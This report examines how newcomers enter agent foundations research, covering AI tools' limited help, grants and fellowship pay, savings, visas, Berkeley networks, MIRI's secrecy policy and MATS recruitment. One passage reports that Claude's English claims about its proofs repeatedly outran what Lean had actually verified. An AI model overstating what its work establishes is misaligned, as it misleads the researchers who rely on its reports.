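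Gowers saw a difficulty for beginners, because models can now solve the gentle open problems that supervisors used to give them. Agent foundations looks vulnerable to this, since models do well on problems that have an easy argument and have received little attention, and very few people have looked at any of the field's problems. For example, a model may soon be able to extend a published theorem to one more case in an evening. Gowers added that students can use the models too. In most of agent foundations, researchers start from a circle of ideas and have to judge which observations are interesting, and Gowers doubted that his experience carries over to areas like that.

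Researchers in the field reported more modest gains. In the discussion thread *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a reply on behalf of Wentworth and Lorell said language models were most useful for finding known facts and almost always useless for anything novel, although coding had become dramatically faster. Lorell later said the newer Fable and Sol models were definite upgrades on the things earlier models already did fairly well, but he had not reached a verdict on novel theory.

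In *What comes with cheap math* (2026), an experienced agent foundations researcher describes spending two months with Claude on a model of when one idealized reasoner should trust another. Anson Berns, who had joined through weekly office hours, also worked on it. Claude wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but the pair several times found a big gap between what Claude claimed in English and what Lean had verified. The researcher felt able to keep making progress in a new way but could not say that the work had gone faster, and then spent weeks trying to understand the results. Lean checks only the proof, so someone still has to judge the definitions and spot any convenient assumption.

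*How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reported that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches, but somebody has to supply the sketch. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) described how a physics professor supervised Claude through a paper in two weeks, when the usual time is a year. He went through more than 110 drafts, and his account was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect* (Africa, 2026) argued that the main bottleneck in alignment is turning vague concerns into precise questions and judging whether they capture the right concern. Africa did not expect AI to replace that judgement within eighteen months, and he expected the returns to senior researchers with good taste to rise sharply. If he is right, AI may widen the gap between experts and beginners at first, because experts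 have more of the judgement that AI lacks.

Language models are most likely to save newcomers time by helping them learn. A newcomer can ask a model to explain a proof at the right level, or to produce a translation like the one of Brudno's paper. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) thought that some use of language models began to help his own understanding on balance in 2026, but he still called the effect relatively small. A beginner might gain more, having more standard material to learn, or might lose by letting the model do the exercises that build judgement. Nobody has compared newcomers who learned with and without such help. Dovetail has not shortened its programme. The listing *Research Fellowship (2026)* again offers ten weeks and asks for a write-up or a talk at the end, though a ten-week trial may suit the group for other reasons.

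## Money, and why savings matter

Ten paid weeks help only someone who already knows the mathematics, and almost nobody pays a newcomer to learn it. Few organizations hire people to do agent foundations, so a researcher can finish preparing and still have no employer. Such researchers live on a mix of short grants, donations, side jobs, university posts, family support and savings. How long their money lasts affects who is still working on the subject when the first results arrive.

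### How people support themselves

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021) describes how this can go well. Wentworth was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made small grants mostly for AI safety, usually answered in about a month. But he left his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and didn't receive his first grant until late 2019. He tried a few other things in between, and he guessed that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted would need a few months. He doesn't say what he lived on before the grant, though savings from the job seem likely.

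Steven Byrnes, one of the two individuals in McAleese's table, kept his job until he had a grant. He wrote in the comments on Wentworth's essay that he took up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while he had a full-time job and children, and began looking for funding around June 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected him and explained exactly what he was missing, but he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile somebody passed his application around, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. He found the hobby exhausting and warned that some jobs leave no time or energy for one.

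Byrnes took longer to get funded than Wentworth. Wentworth risked his income and Byrnes gave up his evenings, so someone with neither savings nor spare evenings could not have done what either of them did.

Another reader, who had just given notice and had about three years of runway, still felt the move was "a huge gamble" and wanted to find out quickly whether they were cut out for research. They proposed trying for eight weeks, and Wentworth thought 12 to 16 would be more appropriate. A 16-week trial would use up about a tenth of this reader's runway, but nearly all the savings of someone who had only four months' worth. A third reader, unhappy in academia, was waiting for financial and other safety nets before doing "anything remotely brave", and until then planned only to read, write and talk to people on the side.

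These comments come from people who chose to tell their stories, so they can't show how many agent foundations researchers have private means. The reader with three years of runway gave the only figure, and there is no sign that this person ever entered the field.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Altair $60,000 for the first Dovetail fellowship and allowed him to take all of it as salary. He planned to spend about that much on the fellowship, mainly on the fellows' pay, and had been paying one future fellow with his own money before the grant arrived. In his account, he doesn't say what he lived on himself. He also set up a donation page, but asked people who earn their living in AI safety not to use it, because taxes and fees would reduce the money at each transfer.

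A university post offers a steadier income, and Wentworth thought academics could direct much of their research towards alignment without leaving their posts. A seventh-year doctoral student replied that a doctorate prepares people broadly for a year or two and then narrows, and that their own thesis was unlikely to help with alignment. A doctoral stipend can therefore support someone while they learn the mathematics, but they may then have to spend several years on something else to keep it.

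### What grants pay and how long they take

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and announced its closure in August 2026. EA Funds, the organization that ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former chair's account, the fund accepted 34 of 211 applications in 2020 and 263 of 878, or 30%, in the year to March 2023. Those 263 grants totaled about $9.1 million, or roughly $35,000 each, which is less than five months of Wentworth's 2021 income. The averages include grants to organizations, so they are only a rough guide to what one person could expect.

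Grants for preparation usually last a few months. The recipient of a five-month grant wrote in *Reflections on my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant* that the same learning would have taken a lot longer without the grant, even though they managed fewer good hours than the 25 a week they had planned. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, from the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives examples of independent study lasting three to six months. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each. The foundation also funds degrees. It may turn down applicants with equivalent support elsewhere and may change a grant if the recipient's income changes. According to a grant record copied by Longterm Wiki, MIRI once received $150,000 for a similar scheme to let programmers and other technical people leave their jobs for three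 to six months.

Three to six months makes sense when there is a job at the end. Coefficient Giving gives the example of a physics graduate who retrains for interpretability, and it describes past recipients who went on to the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. In agent foundations there is rarely such a job, and six months may not be enough to produce a first result.

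Grantees also have to wait, and the wait depends on the funder. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor takes applications from individuals at any time, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. Habryka (2026) launched *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where several donors share the cost of projects they want to support, and expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, is larger than most but accepts only incorporated organizations, according to the listings site Granted AI, so an independent researcher would have to set up an organization or find one to apply through.

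| Funder | Size | Time to a decision | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, early 2025 | about $43,000 on average, all years | about six weeks from the deadline, with payment in April | yes |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | typically $10,000–150,000 | no target published yet | yes |
| Coefficient Giving, career transitions | set by the applicant's budget | aims for six weeks | yes |
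| *Lightcone Commons* | no set size | about two months from the deadline, then up to a month for payment | yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $14–28 million in total | April deadline, results in autumn | no |

If the wait for a grant is three months, someone living on a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one halfway through the first. By then a newcomer to agent foundations may have only just understood the problems and would have little to show. When a commenter complained about the delay, Habryka replied that people will usually wait about two months after the first round, that he hopes to move to monthly rounds, and that some donors will let trusted people make small grants within a week or two.

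Funding an individual also takes more work per dollar than funding an established charity. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's outgoing head explained that many of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, were legally complex. They took disproportionate time, and he found himself avoiding some of them. This was one of several reasons he gave for closing the fund, along with the arrival of more funders and the managers' wish to do other work. He said the new fund can still make such grants and that EA Funds is trying to simplify the process.

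### What Dovetail pays, and what experiments pay

Dovetail's fellowships provide the clearest public record of how pay has changed for people starting in agent foundations. In 2024–25, Dovetail paid its four fellows $25 an hour from the Long-Term Future Fund grant. They worked fewer hours than Altair had planned and had received an average of about $6,000 each by mid-February. For 2025, with funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dovetail offered £36,000 a year in proportion to time worked, or about £17 an hour for a 40-hour week. The first fellows' rate was about £20 an hour at $1.25 to the pound, so pay had probably fallen slightly.

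Dovetail (2026) then raised the rate by 73% to £62,400, or £30 an hour. The AI-written listing *Research Fellowship (2026)* still gives £36,000, apparently carried over from the previous year, but Dovetail's own advertisement is more reliable. Both years' fellowships allow half-time work, which helps people with another job. Shortlisted applicants receive £200 for writing a research proposal, which should take six to ten hours.

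Empirical work can pay much more. Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which people spend four months on a mostly empirical safety project, advertised a stipend of £2,310 a week in Britain for its 2026 cohorts, or roughly £40,000 in total. Dovetail's 2026 rate is £1,200 a week, or £12,000 for ten weeks, up from about £690 a week in 2025. Anthropic is a rich company, and one programme does not show what empirical safety work pays on average. But a mathematician who can also program may well be choosing between offers like these, and someone with rent to pay has a good reason to choose the empirical work.

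### A worked example

Suppose a newcomer in Britain needs 24 months of full-time preparation and spends £2,000 a month. The newcomer has no other income, no debts and nobody to support. These assumptions are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and 24 months is not an estimate of how long preparation takes. It would suit someone who still has to learn much of the mathematics. The cost is

24 × £2,000 = £48,000.

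Ten weeks at Dovetail's 2025 rate would pay about £6,900 before tax (£36,000 × 10/52), which is 14% of the total. Ten weeks at the 2026 rate would pay £12,000 before tax, or 25%. The newcomer would still need to find about £41,000 at the 2025 rate or £36,000 at the 2026 rate.

Dovetail wants people who are ready to start research at graduate level, so its funding mostly comes after the preparation. If the fellowship starts in month 25, the newcomer needs the whole £48,000 in advance. Saving that much would take eight years at £500 a month and less than three at £1,500.

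The total is sensitive to the assumptions. A recent mathematics graduate might need only six months, which would cost £12,000. A newcomer who can live with parents for £800 a month would need £19,200 for the full two years, while one who supports a child on £3,500 a month would need £84,000. These differences are unrelated to the newcomers' mathematical ability.

The fellowship also leaves little to live on afterwards. Ten weeks of living costs come to about £4,600, which would leave a fellow with £2,300 at the 2025 rate or £7,400 at the 2026 rate, before tax. A fellow who then applied for a grant and waited three months for the money would spend £6,000. The 2026 fellow could just cover that, but the 2025 fellow would run out of money after about five weeks.

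### Visas and dependants

In its 2025 advertisement, Dovetail said it preferred people in the UK. By 2026 its funding conditions required applicants to live in the UK and be eligible to work there. Dovetail's members in May 2025 included undergraduates at São Paulo and Harvard, who could not have applied for the 2026 fellowship while living where they studied. The better-paid fellowship was therefore open to fewer people.

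Coefficient Giving accepts career applications from any country, but a grant does not give anyone the right to live near other researchers. Britain's Skilled Worker visa, for instance, requires an employer to sponsor the applicant, and an independent researcher has no employer. Researchers who stay in their home country can have trouble receiving the money. Habryka accepts applications from anywhere but warns that he has found it almost impossible to send grants to India and Russia. An Indian reader pointed out that India's law on foreign donations exempts payment for services, so a research contract might work where a grant would not. Habryka thought this a fair point and said he would look into it.

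Much less is known about dependants. Byrnes mentions children, and he also kept his job and didn't want to move to another city. Wentworth gives a more general reason to think family obligations matter. He wrote that the causes associated with effective altruism, including alignment, had drawn largely on undergraduates, partly because they were "willing to work for peanuts". He thought this left alignment short of people with broad technical knowledge, which takes years to acquire. Altair, who was in his mid-thirties, said everyone he had worked with was notably younger. Low pay could explain this, but so could a fellowship format aimed at people early in their careers, and he turned away some applicants for being too advanced.

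### Evidence from science at large

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether researchers accept lower wages for scientific freedom. He surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral work and compared the job offers each had received, because comparing salaries between people would mislead if the best scientists get both more money and more freedom. Among offers to the same person, those from employers that let their scientists do and publish science paid roughly a quarter less.

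This makes it plausible that some people choose agent foundations over better-paid work because they want to choose their own problems. But Stern's biologists were choosing between salaries, and someone who gives up a quarter of a good salary can still pay the rent. Anyone who works unpaid for a year needs another source of money, however much they value the freedom. Dovetail's 2025 rate was also about 70% below Anthropic's stipend, a much bigger gap than the one Stern measured, though the two programmes want different skills and these were not offers to the same person.

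For *Socioeconomic Roots of Academic Faculty*, Allison Morgan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,204 tenure-track academics in eight disciplines in the United States. They found that these academics were up to 25 times more likely than the general population to have a parent with a doctorate. The proportion with such a parent was nearly twice as high at prestigious universities and had been stable for about 50 years.

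Besides money, a parent with a doctorate often provides knowledge of how research careers work, and may have taught the child to expect one. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the difference would disappear if families had equal money. It also covers only people who got academic posts, so it can't show at what point the others dropped out. American doctoral students in the sciences usually receive a stipend, which suggests that paying people to train does not by itself remove the effect of family background.

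Family money could matter more or less in agent foundations than in academia. Newcomers don't need a doctorate, so a gifted person from a poor family could in principle skip the long academic route, as Altair did without a degree. But they also go without a doctoral stipend, and having a family that can support an adult child for two years is an advantage in any country. Nobody has asked agent foundations researchers about their parents' education or income, and the narrow group is too small for a comparison like Morgan's.

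### Was money really the constraint?

Wentworth thought in 2021 that funding was not scarce. He wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund complained of having too few good projects to fund. He guessed that a large majority of applicants who could clearly explain the most important problems and how they would solve them got funded. In the comments he described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on which ones deserved funding, because there was enough money to support work based on views they thought were probably wrong. On this account, most people who went without funding had failed to show the evaluators a plausible way their research would help. Some may still have had a good plan, since Wentworth also wrote that explaining one clearly is hard even for people who understand the problem.

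Wentworth had received several grants and knew some of the grantmakers, so he saw the system from a favourable position. His argument also starts with someone who can already write a convincing research strategy. He says little about people who could have written one after a year of study but couldn't afford the year.

Funding also became scarcer after he wrote. In its April 2023 grant report, the Long-Term Future Fund said it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard because it was unsure of its future income. The fund's managers wanted to make those grants, so money was the constraint for those applicants. Two years later, EA Funds told individuals to expect delays after a pause in grantmaking.

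Total funding is no longer the problem. According to a MATS listing for work with Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Paying all fifteen people in the narrow group at Dovetail's 2026 rate would cost about £940,000 a year, less than 1% of that. If agent foundations receives little from budgets of this size, the reason must be the funders' judgement or how they work.

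Granted AI describes Open Philanthropy's technical call as meant for research on large language models, or work with insights that transfer to them. Dovetail says that none of its work involves machine learning as such, though its theorems should apply to machine-learning systems, so it would have to argue that its work qualifies. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is open to individuals but is not mainly meant for direct research. Fund managers have also disagreed about whether people can do great work alone, and some want applicants to explain why no organization would suit them. Even MIRI, which knew the field best, gave up its agent foundations team because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. A funder who agrees has a reason to refuse even a strong application.

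The other difficulty is a shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, claims that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of it is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. Coefficient Giving is trying to fill these jobs, so it has an interest in calling them crucial. But the post suggests that a new grantmaker there might distribute $30 million in a year, which would take nearly 500 grants the size of the £48,000 in the example above, or about two every working day. Such a grantmaker will naturally prefer larger projects. EA Funds argues that the shortage is of organizations able to use the money, and most agent foundations researchers don't belong to one.

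Some public money reaches theory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds Dovetail, and the research agenda on UK AISI's *Learning Theory* page, part of the institute's programme for funding alignment research, includes a question built on Kosoy's work. The question is how to describe hypotheses about the world so that an agent can plan well, with proven limits on its mistakes, in a realistic amount of computing time. Funders will evidently consider parts of the subject when someone states them as precise problems. This favours researchers who have already done the slow work of finding the right formulation, and they needed an income while doing it.

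The first *Lightcone Commons* round should provide better evidence. Habryka planned to announce its recommendations around 23 October 2026. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, who both worked on the tiling problem, so they are very unlikely to reject an agent foundations proposal because the subject is unfamiliar. They might still reject it for the reason MIRI gave in 2024.

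## Learning the field through personal contacts in Berkeley and online

Yudkowsky and Soares can judge an agent foundations proposal because they spent years in the small circle that developed the subject. Newcomers usually have to get to know someone in that circle before anyone can judge them or teach them much.

### Why reading is not enough

A student of number theory can buy a textbook, read the journals and find a supervisor at most large universities. In 2018, MIRI recommended that people learning agent foundations use a reading list and a set of exercises by its researcher Scott Garrabrant on fixed points, which are things that an operation leaves unchanged. Such exercises teach the mathematics that researchers use, but they can't teach which problems are worth working on.

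Published papers don't teach that very well either. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that he kept meeting deep misunderstandings among people who had read some of MIRI's papers and tried to work out the motivation. MIRI was aiming at what he called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. But such results usually sound obvious once stated. Soares admitted that his own academic papers poorly explained what he had been confused about, whereas a newcomer can ask about this in conversation.

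MIRI also used to hire only people whose research taste matched its own extremely closely. Taste is hard to show on an application form, and people learn it largely by watching someone else choose problems.

Newcomers have few researchers to learn from. Altair could not keep up with four fellows on four projects. If everyone in the narrow group of fifteen took on four newcomers, the field could train sixty at a time, and his experience suggests that four each is too many. Other kinds of AI safety research have far more teachers. The MATS mentoring programme had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in summer 2026. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

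### Forum posts instead of journals

Researchers in agent foundations publish much of their work on LessWrong, where anyone can read it for free and comment. Altair thinks the community is mostly wrong to publish so little formally and should try harder to be legible to other researchers. But he believes academic incentives practically require authors to write in ways that are harder to understand, and he thinks turning Dovetail's early work into papers would mostly have wasted readers' time. He aims to get results first and then convert them into papers, though he is open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results.

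MIRI's history gives some support to his wish for legibility. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. MIRI released its paper on logical induction the following month. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed that paper very positively. Another reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then funded more groups in the area, so a grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Still, a reviewer outside the circle could assess logical induction only because its inventors had written it up in full.

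Forum posts can be published faster than journal papers, and can include work that journals may not accept. Soares complained that AI had no venue where a researcher could say, in effect, "we used to be confused about this, and now we're a little less confused". A researcher can say that in a forum post, or post a half-formed definition and have readers criticize it within days. When Altair wrote that he had never felt the need for an experiment, an outsider to the field argued with him at length in the comments, which would be very unlikely in a mathematics journal.

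Forum posts are harder on newcomers than on authors. Nobody has to referee them, so a beginner can't easily tell a sound argument from a popular one. A mathematician who has never heard of LessWrong is also unlikely to come across them. Researchers can use both forum posts and papers, as MIRI did for *Embedded Agency*. Posting definitions early and writing a paper when a theorem is ready, as Demski and colleagues did with tiling, seems better than only posting or only writing papers.

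### How Berkeley became the centre

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. For some years it was better known for conferences than for mathematics. It held its first Singularity Summit, a public event about the future of AI, at Stanford in 2006. It began taking summer interns in 2008 and started a visiting fellows programme in 2009.

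Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009. That same year, MIRI called it a key venue for recruitment and said many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the organization there. Several of its larger donors first heard of MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction Yudkowsky began in 2010. People could therefore find the field from anywhere with an internet connection, but the next step was usually an in-person event.

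In 2013 MIRI decided to put less effort into outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. Between November 2012 and May 2014 it ran seven workshops on logic, probability and reflection, most lasting about a week. In 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that had formed around the same community, ran a summer fellows programme, which Timelines describes as relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. From 2018 the two organizations also ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, including eight in the first year.

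The Center for Human-Compatible AI is at UC Berkeley, MATS runs part of its programme in the city, and Lightcone, which maintains LessWrong, has a conference venue there called Lighthaven. MATS scholars generally share an office with others who have the same mentor, and MATS holds seminars and social events for the whole group. A newcomer to Berkeley could therefore, within a few weeks, meet most of the people who might later employ, fund or recommend them.

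### How particular people came in

Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI announced in March 2014 that it had hired him, and he became its executive director in June 2015. His walkthrough of the tiling problem, also written in 2013, gave MIRI evidence of his ability beyond the week-long workshop.

Thomas Larsen had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a difficult theory from Kosoy's research programme, because he liked mathematics, but he had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He joined MATS in the summer of 2022 with Wentworth as his mentor, returned the next winter with Soares, and continued the work at MIRI. In a testimonial on the MATS website, he says the programme helped him learn more than three times faster than studying alone. MATS chooses favourable testimonials, and nobody measured the rate. But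 his description of what changed is specific, and it is plausible because he could already do the mathematics and needed someone to show him what it was for.

Altair has been part of the community since about 2010, before MIRI turned to mathematics. Harwood, who now runs the Dovetail fellowship with him, came in through AI Safety Camp, and Anson Berns came in through weekly office hours. Santiago Cifuentes found LessWrong in 2023 while looking for material on rationality, read it without participating for about two years, and became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025. Margot Stakenborg, a fellow in the same round, had a background in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics and had been learning about AI interpretability for some years.

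Between reading about the field and getting a job in it, nearly all of these people went through a stage where an established researcher could watch them work. For Soares it was a workshop and for Larsen a mentoring programme. But the accounts all come from people who succeeded. Someone who wrote to researchers, heard nothing back and went into another field has little reason to describe it on LessWrong.

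### MIRI's unpublished years

In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to track rounding errors, but it doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing it can do no harm. Probability theory doesn't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that do. Researchers can't easily know in advance which kind of result they will find. Soares reported that many at MIRI were flinching away from ideas for this reason, and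 that they could think more freely in closed retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. He also expected to save time spent explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with them. MIRI would also get less feedback from outside, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would speed up research overall.

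Demski, who worked under the policy, thought the lack of outside feedback slowed research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he accepted that some work should be secret, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities, but he couldn't see how MIRI's secret work was supposed to do any good. There was always an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if its researchers found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. After leaving, he planned to write more on LessWrong, perhaps publish academic papers, and open some of his research video calls to the public.

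The record fits Demski's view better, though it can't settle the matter. In December 2020, MIRI reported slow progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, which the policy mainly protected, and said it needed to change course. Those directions may have been unpromising anyway. Over the same period, Garrabrant, who was at MIRI, published his work on Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent and its environment, and then on finite factored sets, an alternative to the standard mathematical treatment of cause and effect. This work was open for outsiders to build on, and Dovetail's first fellows read a paper on factored space models, which developed from finite factored sets. The value of the secret work is much harder to assess because outsiders had no chance to build on it.

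Soares defended the policy by citing the example of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. That seems right, but Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, so the example shows at least as clearly that someone outside the laboratory has to see the rough version. Waiting until the ideas are clear risks excluding the person who would have clarified them.

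The policy affected donors unevenly. MIRI's annual fundraiser brought in $2.5 million in 2017, $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI's own review listed secrecy as one of eight possible reasons for the low 2019 total, alongside the fall in cryptocurrency prices and a change in American tax law, so secrecy may explain only a small part of the drop. Large funders did not withdraw, and in February 2020, fifteen months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to MIRI up to then. A stranger deciding whether to give $500 had much less information than people with access to MIRI's staff, who could still form an opinion of the organization.

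Prospective researchers were in the same position as the stranger. Soares mentioned that he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and added in a footnote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually". Students interested in tiling then knew that a solution existed but couldn't read it. The surest way to find out was to join MIRI, and few people did. MIRI had aimed to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, but its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three hires since the previous fundraiser and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. MIRI had still been the field's main employer, so for several years the largest group of experienced people was also the hardest to learn from at a distance.

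### Who hears about openings

Altair's fourteen applicants for the first Dovetail fellowship fell fairly clearly into two clusters. Some were already "spiritually" part of the agent foundations and LessWrong community, as he put it. Others seemed to be applying to anything vaguely related to AI, and he suspected they had seen the advertisement in one of the larger Slack workspaces where he posted it.

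With $60,000 and three months, Altair was right to prefer people who knew what they were applying for, even if his rejection of some of the second group can look like favouritism. We can learn more from who was missing. Altair doesn't describe a third cluster of, say, probability theorists who had never read LessWrong but found the problems interesting. With fourteen applicants, a few such people could be absent by chance. The advertisement may also never have reached them, since it appeared on LessWrong and in AI-related chat groups. If so, Altair couldn't have distinguished interest in the subject from membership of the community, because everyone he saw with one also had the other.

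The later round was somewhat more mixed. Of the six fellows who introduced themselves on LessWrong, Cifuentes had been reading it since 2023 and Robert Adragna since 2024, while Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, had known about LessWrong and AI safety for only about a year. The other three didn't say. Altair set up the comment thread because he likes fellows to post their work on the forum and, he explained, everyone needs a bit of karma to get started. Karma is the score a user earns from other readers' votes. Those first votes are easier to get for someone whose mentor can open a thread than for a stranger with a good theorem and no introduction.

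MATS is much larger, but it also relies on personal contacts. In its guide, MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts to build a track record and cultivate strong references. According to Kidd, personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants in one recent round, followed by posts on X, courses in AI safety, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. He ranked these sources without giving the size of each, and the ranking covers applicants to a mostly empirical programme.

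### Student clubs and the MATS scholars

Wentworth thinks the field has recruited from the wrong place. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he claims that university effective altruism clubs had for several years been the main way people entered alignment work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Wentworth thinks the clubs attract fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, well below the physics-postdoc level he wants.

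In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd replied that this seemed quite wrong from MATS's perspective. Only about 20% of scholars in roughly the last four rounds had been undergraduates. In summer 2024, MATS had 90 scholars with a typical age of 27. Twelve had finished a doctorate and 11 were working on one.

Earlier figures from MATS support his claim. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that 30% of the 60 scholars in summer 2023 were students and 13% already had a doctorate. Since 10% were in master's programmes and 10% in doctoral programmes, only about 10% can have been undergraduates. In the following winter's round, 48% of the 63 scholars were studying for a degree and 10% had a doctorate. MATS compiled these numbers itself, but a scholar's degree is easy to check, so there's little reason to doubt them.

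The figures show that MATS was not full of undergraduates, but Wentworth's claim was about how people first came into the field. Someone might join a student club at 20, take a job in software and arrive at MATS at 27 through a friend's recommendation. Kidd's list would include the recommendation but not the club. Testing the claim would require asking scholars how they first heard of AI risk, which neither Kidd's list nor the figures on degrees cover.

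Wentworth's complaint about skill also partly holds up. About one scholar in eight had a doctorate in any subject, so most lacked the formal training of a physics postdoc. But Wentworth says the certificate isn't what matters, so his claim is hard to check with figures on education. Kidd asked what evidence he had that another programme, PIBBSS, attracted more competent people. Wentworth answered that he judged mainly by how smart they seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. He thought they also tended to be older, with more research experience, and he suggested looking at applicants' standardized test scores. Kidd replied that MATS doesn't collect those, and that many applicants get full marks on the coding and aptitude tests it does use, so those tests can't distinguish the strongest candidates from other strong ones.

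Student clubs were probably never the main route into agent foundations in particular. People who have publicly described how they entered the field more often mention LessWrong, workshops, AI Safety Camp and MATS. Faustino's route through Condor Camp, which is for students, is the closest to what Wentworth describes.

MATS has become much harder to enter. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* (2025), which adds that most of the people it places are "Iterators", meaning researchers who improve existing lines of work by experiment. The summer 2026 round included a theory track and drew about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places (MATS, 2026). It was also the first round in which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of within each mentor's group. Central review could help applicants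 with no connections, since it holds every candidate to the same standard. But a mentor in an unusual subject may recognize promise that a general reviewer would miss, and with so few places, one unenthusiastic reviewer could be enough to sink an application.

### Whether newcomers still need Berkeley

The pandemic made MIRI less attached to Berkeley. It helped staff relocate in 2020 and reported generally positive results. In October of that year it was considering a move, with New Hampshire and the Toronto area among the candidates. In July 2021 it decided to stay, mainly because it was uncertain about its long-term strategy, but said it would be more flexible about remote work. It closed its agent foundations team in 2024, and the field has had no single dominant employer in Berkeley since.

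London is now the clearest alternative to Berkeley for AI safety in general. MATS's 2024 extension, in which scholars continued their projects for some months, had 36 people split between London, Berkeley and remote work, with two full-time staff managing research in London. For summer 2026, MATS offered places in Berkeley, London or remotely and expected about half the fellows to be international. The location depended on the mentor's preference, so applicants could not simply choose. In agent foundations, Britain has Dovetail, a group with public funding, and several of its members have worked from other countries. Its fellows talk on a Discord server, to which Altair also invited a few outside researchers, and in the first round they organized their own online reading groups. The server was so busy that Altair stopped following every conversation.

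Neither McAleese's count nor Arb Research's lists record where people live, so the share of the field in Berkeley, Britain or continental Europe is unknown. Location matters less than it did in 2014, when the way to learn about MIRI's problems was to spend a week with its researchers. It still matters for joining Dovetail, whose fellows must now live in the UK. Remote work also suits people who already have a mentor better than those still looking for one, because people don't meet strangers by chance on scheduled video calls.

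### Trust and deference

Close networks do some things well that institutions do badly. Researchers can vouch for newcomers they know, and colleagues who share a vocabulary can reject a bad definition in ten minutes. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey of 72 former scholars from the first four MATS rounds, 63% had met research collaborators through the programme. Demski's reputation helped him when he lost his job. He set up a donation page, and someone promptly signed up for $500 a month, then the highest level on offer. Another supporter said Demski's writing had influenced their own research.

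Soares went further, arguing that deconfusion regularly comes from small communities and that early scientific work was often done by people who were solitary or geographically isolated. He thought isolation lets people develop a new way of describing something without constantly translating it into everyone else's language. This history is also subject to a selection effect, because historians write about the isolated groups that turned out to be right, while those that spent decades on a mistaken idea are mostly forgotten.

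Altair has seen people repeatedly obtain funding and attract followers although, in his opinion, they were clearly a poor use of those resources. He partly attributes this to charisma and persuasion bordering on cult behaviour. He tries to be open about the limits of his own skill, but suspects that his self-confidence still leads more easily influenced people to do what he suggests. Beginners are especially exposed to this in agent foundations, because experiments can't correct a mentor's mistakes and few people are able to.

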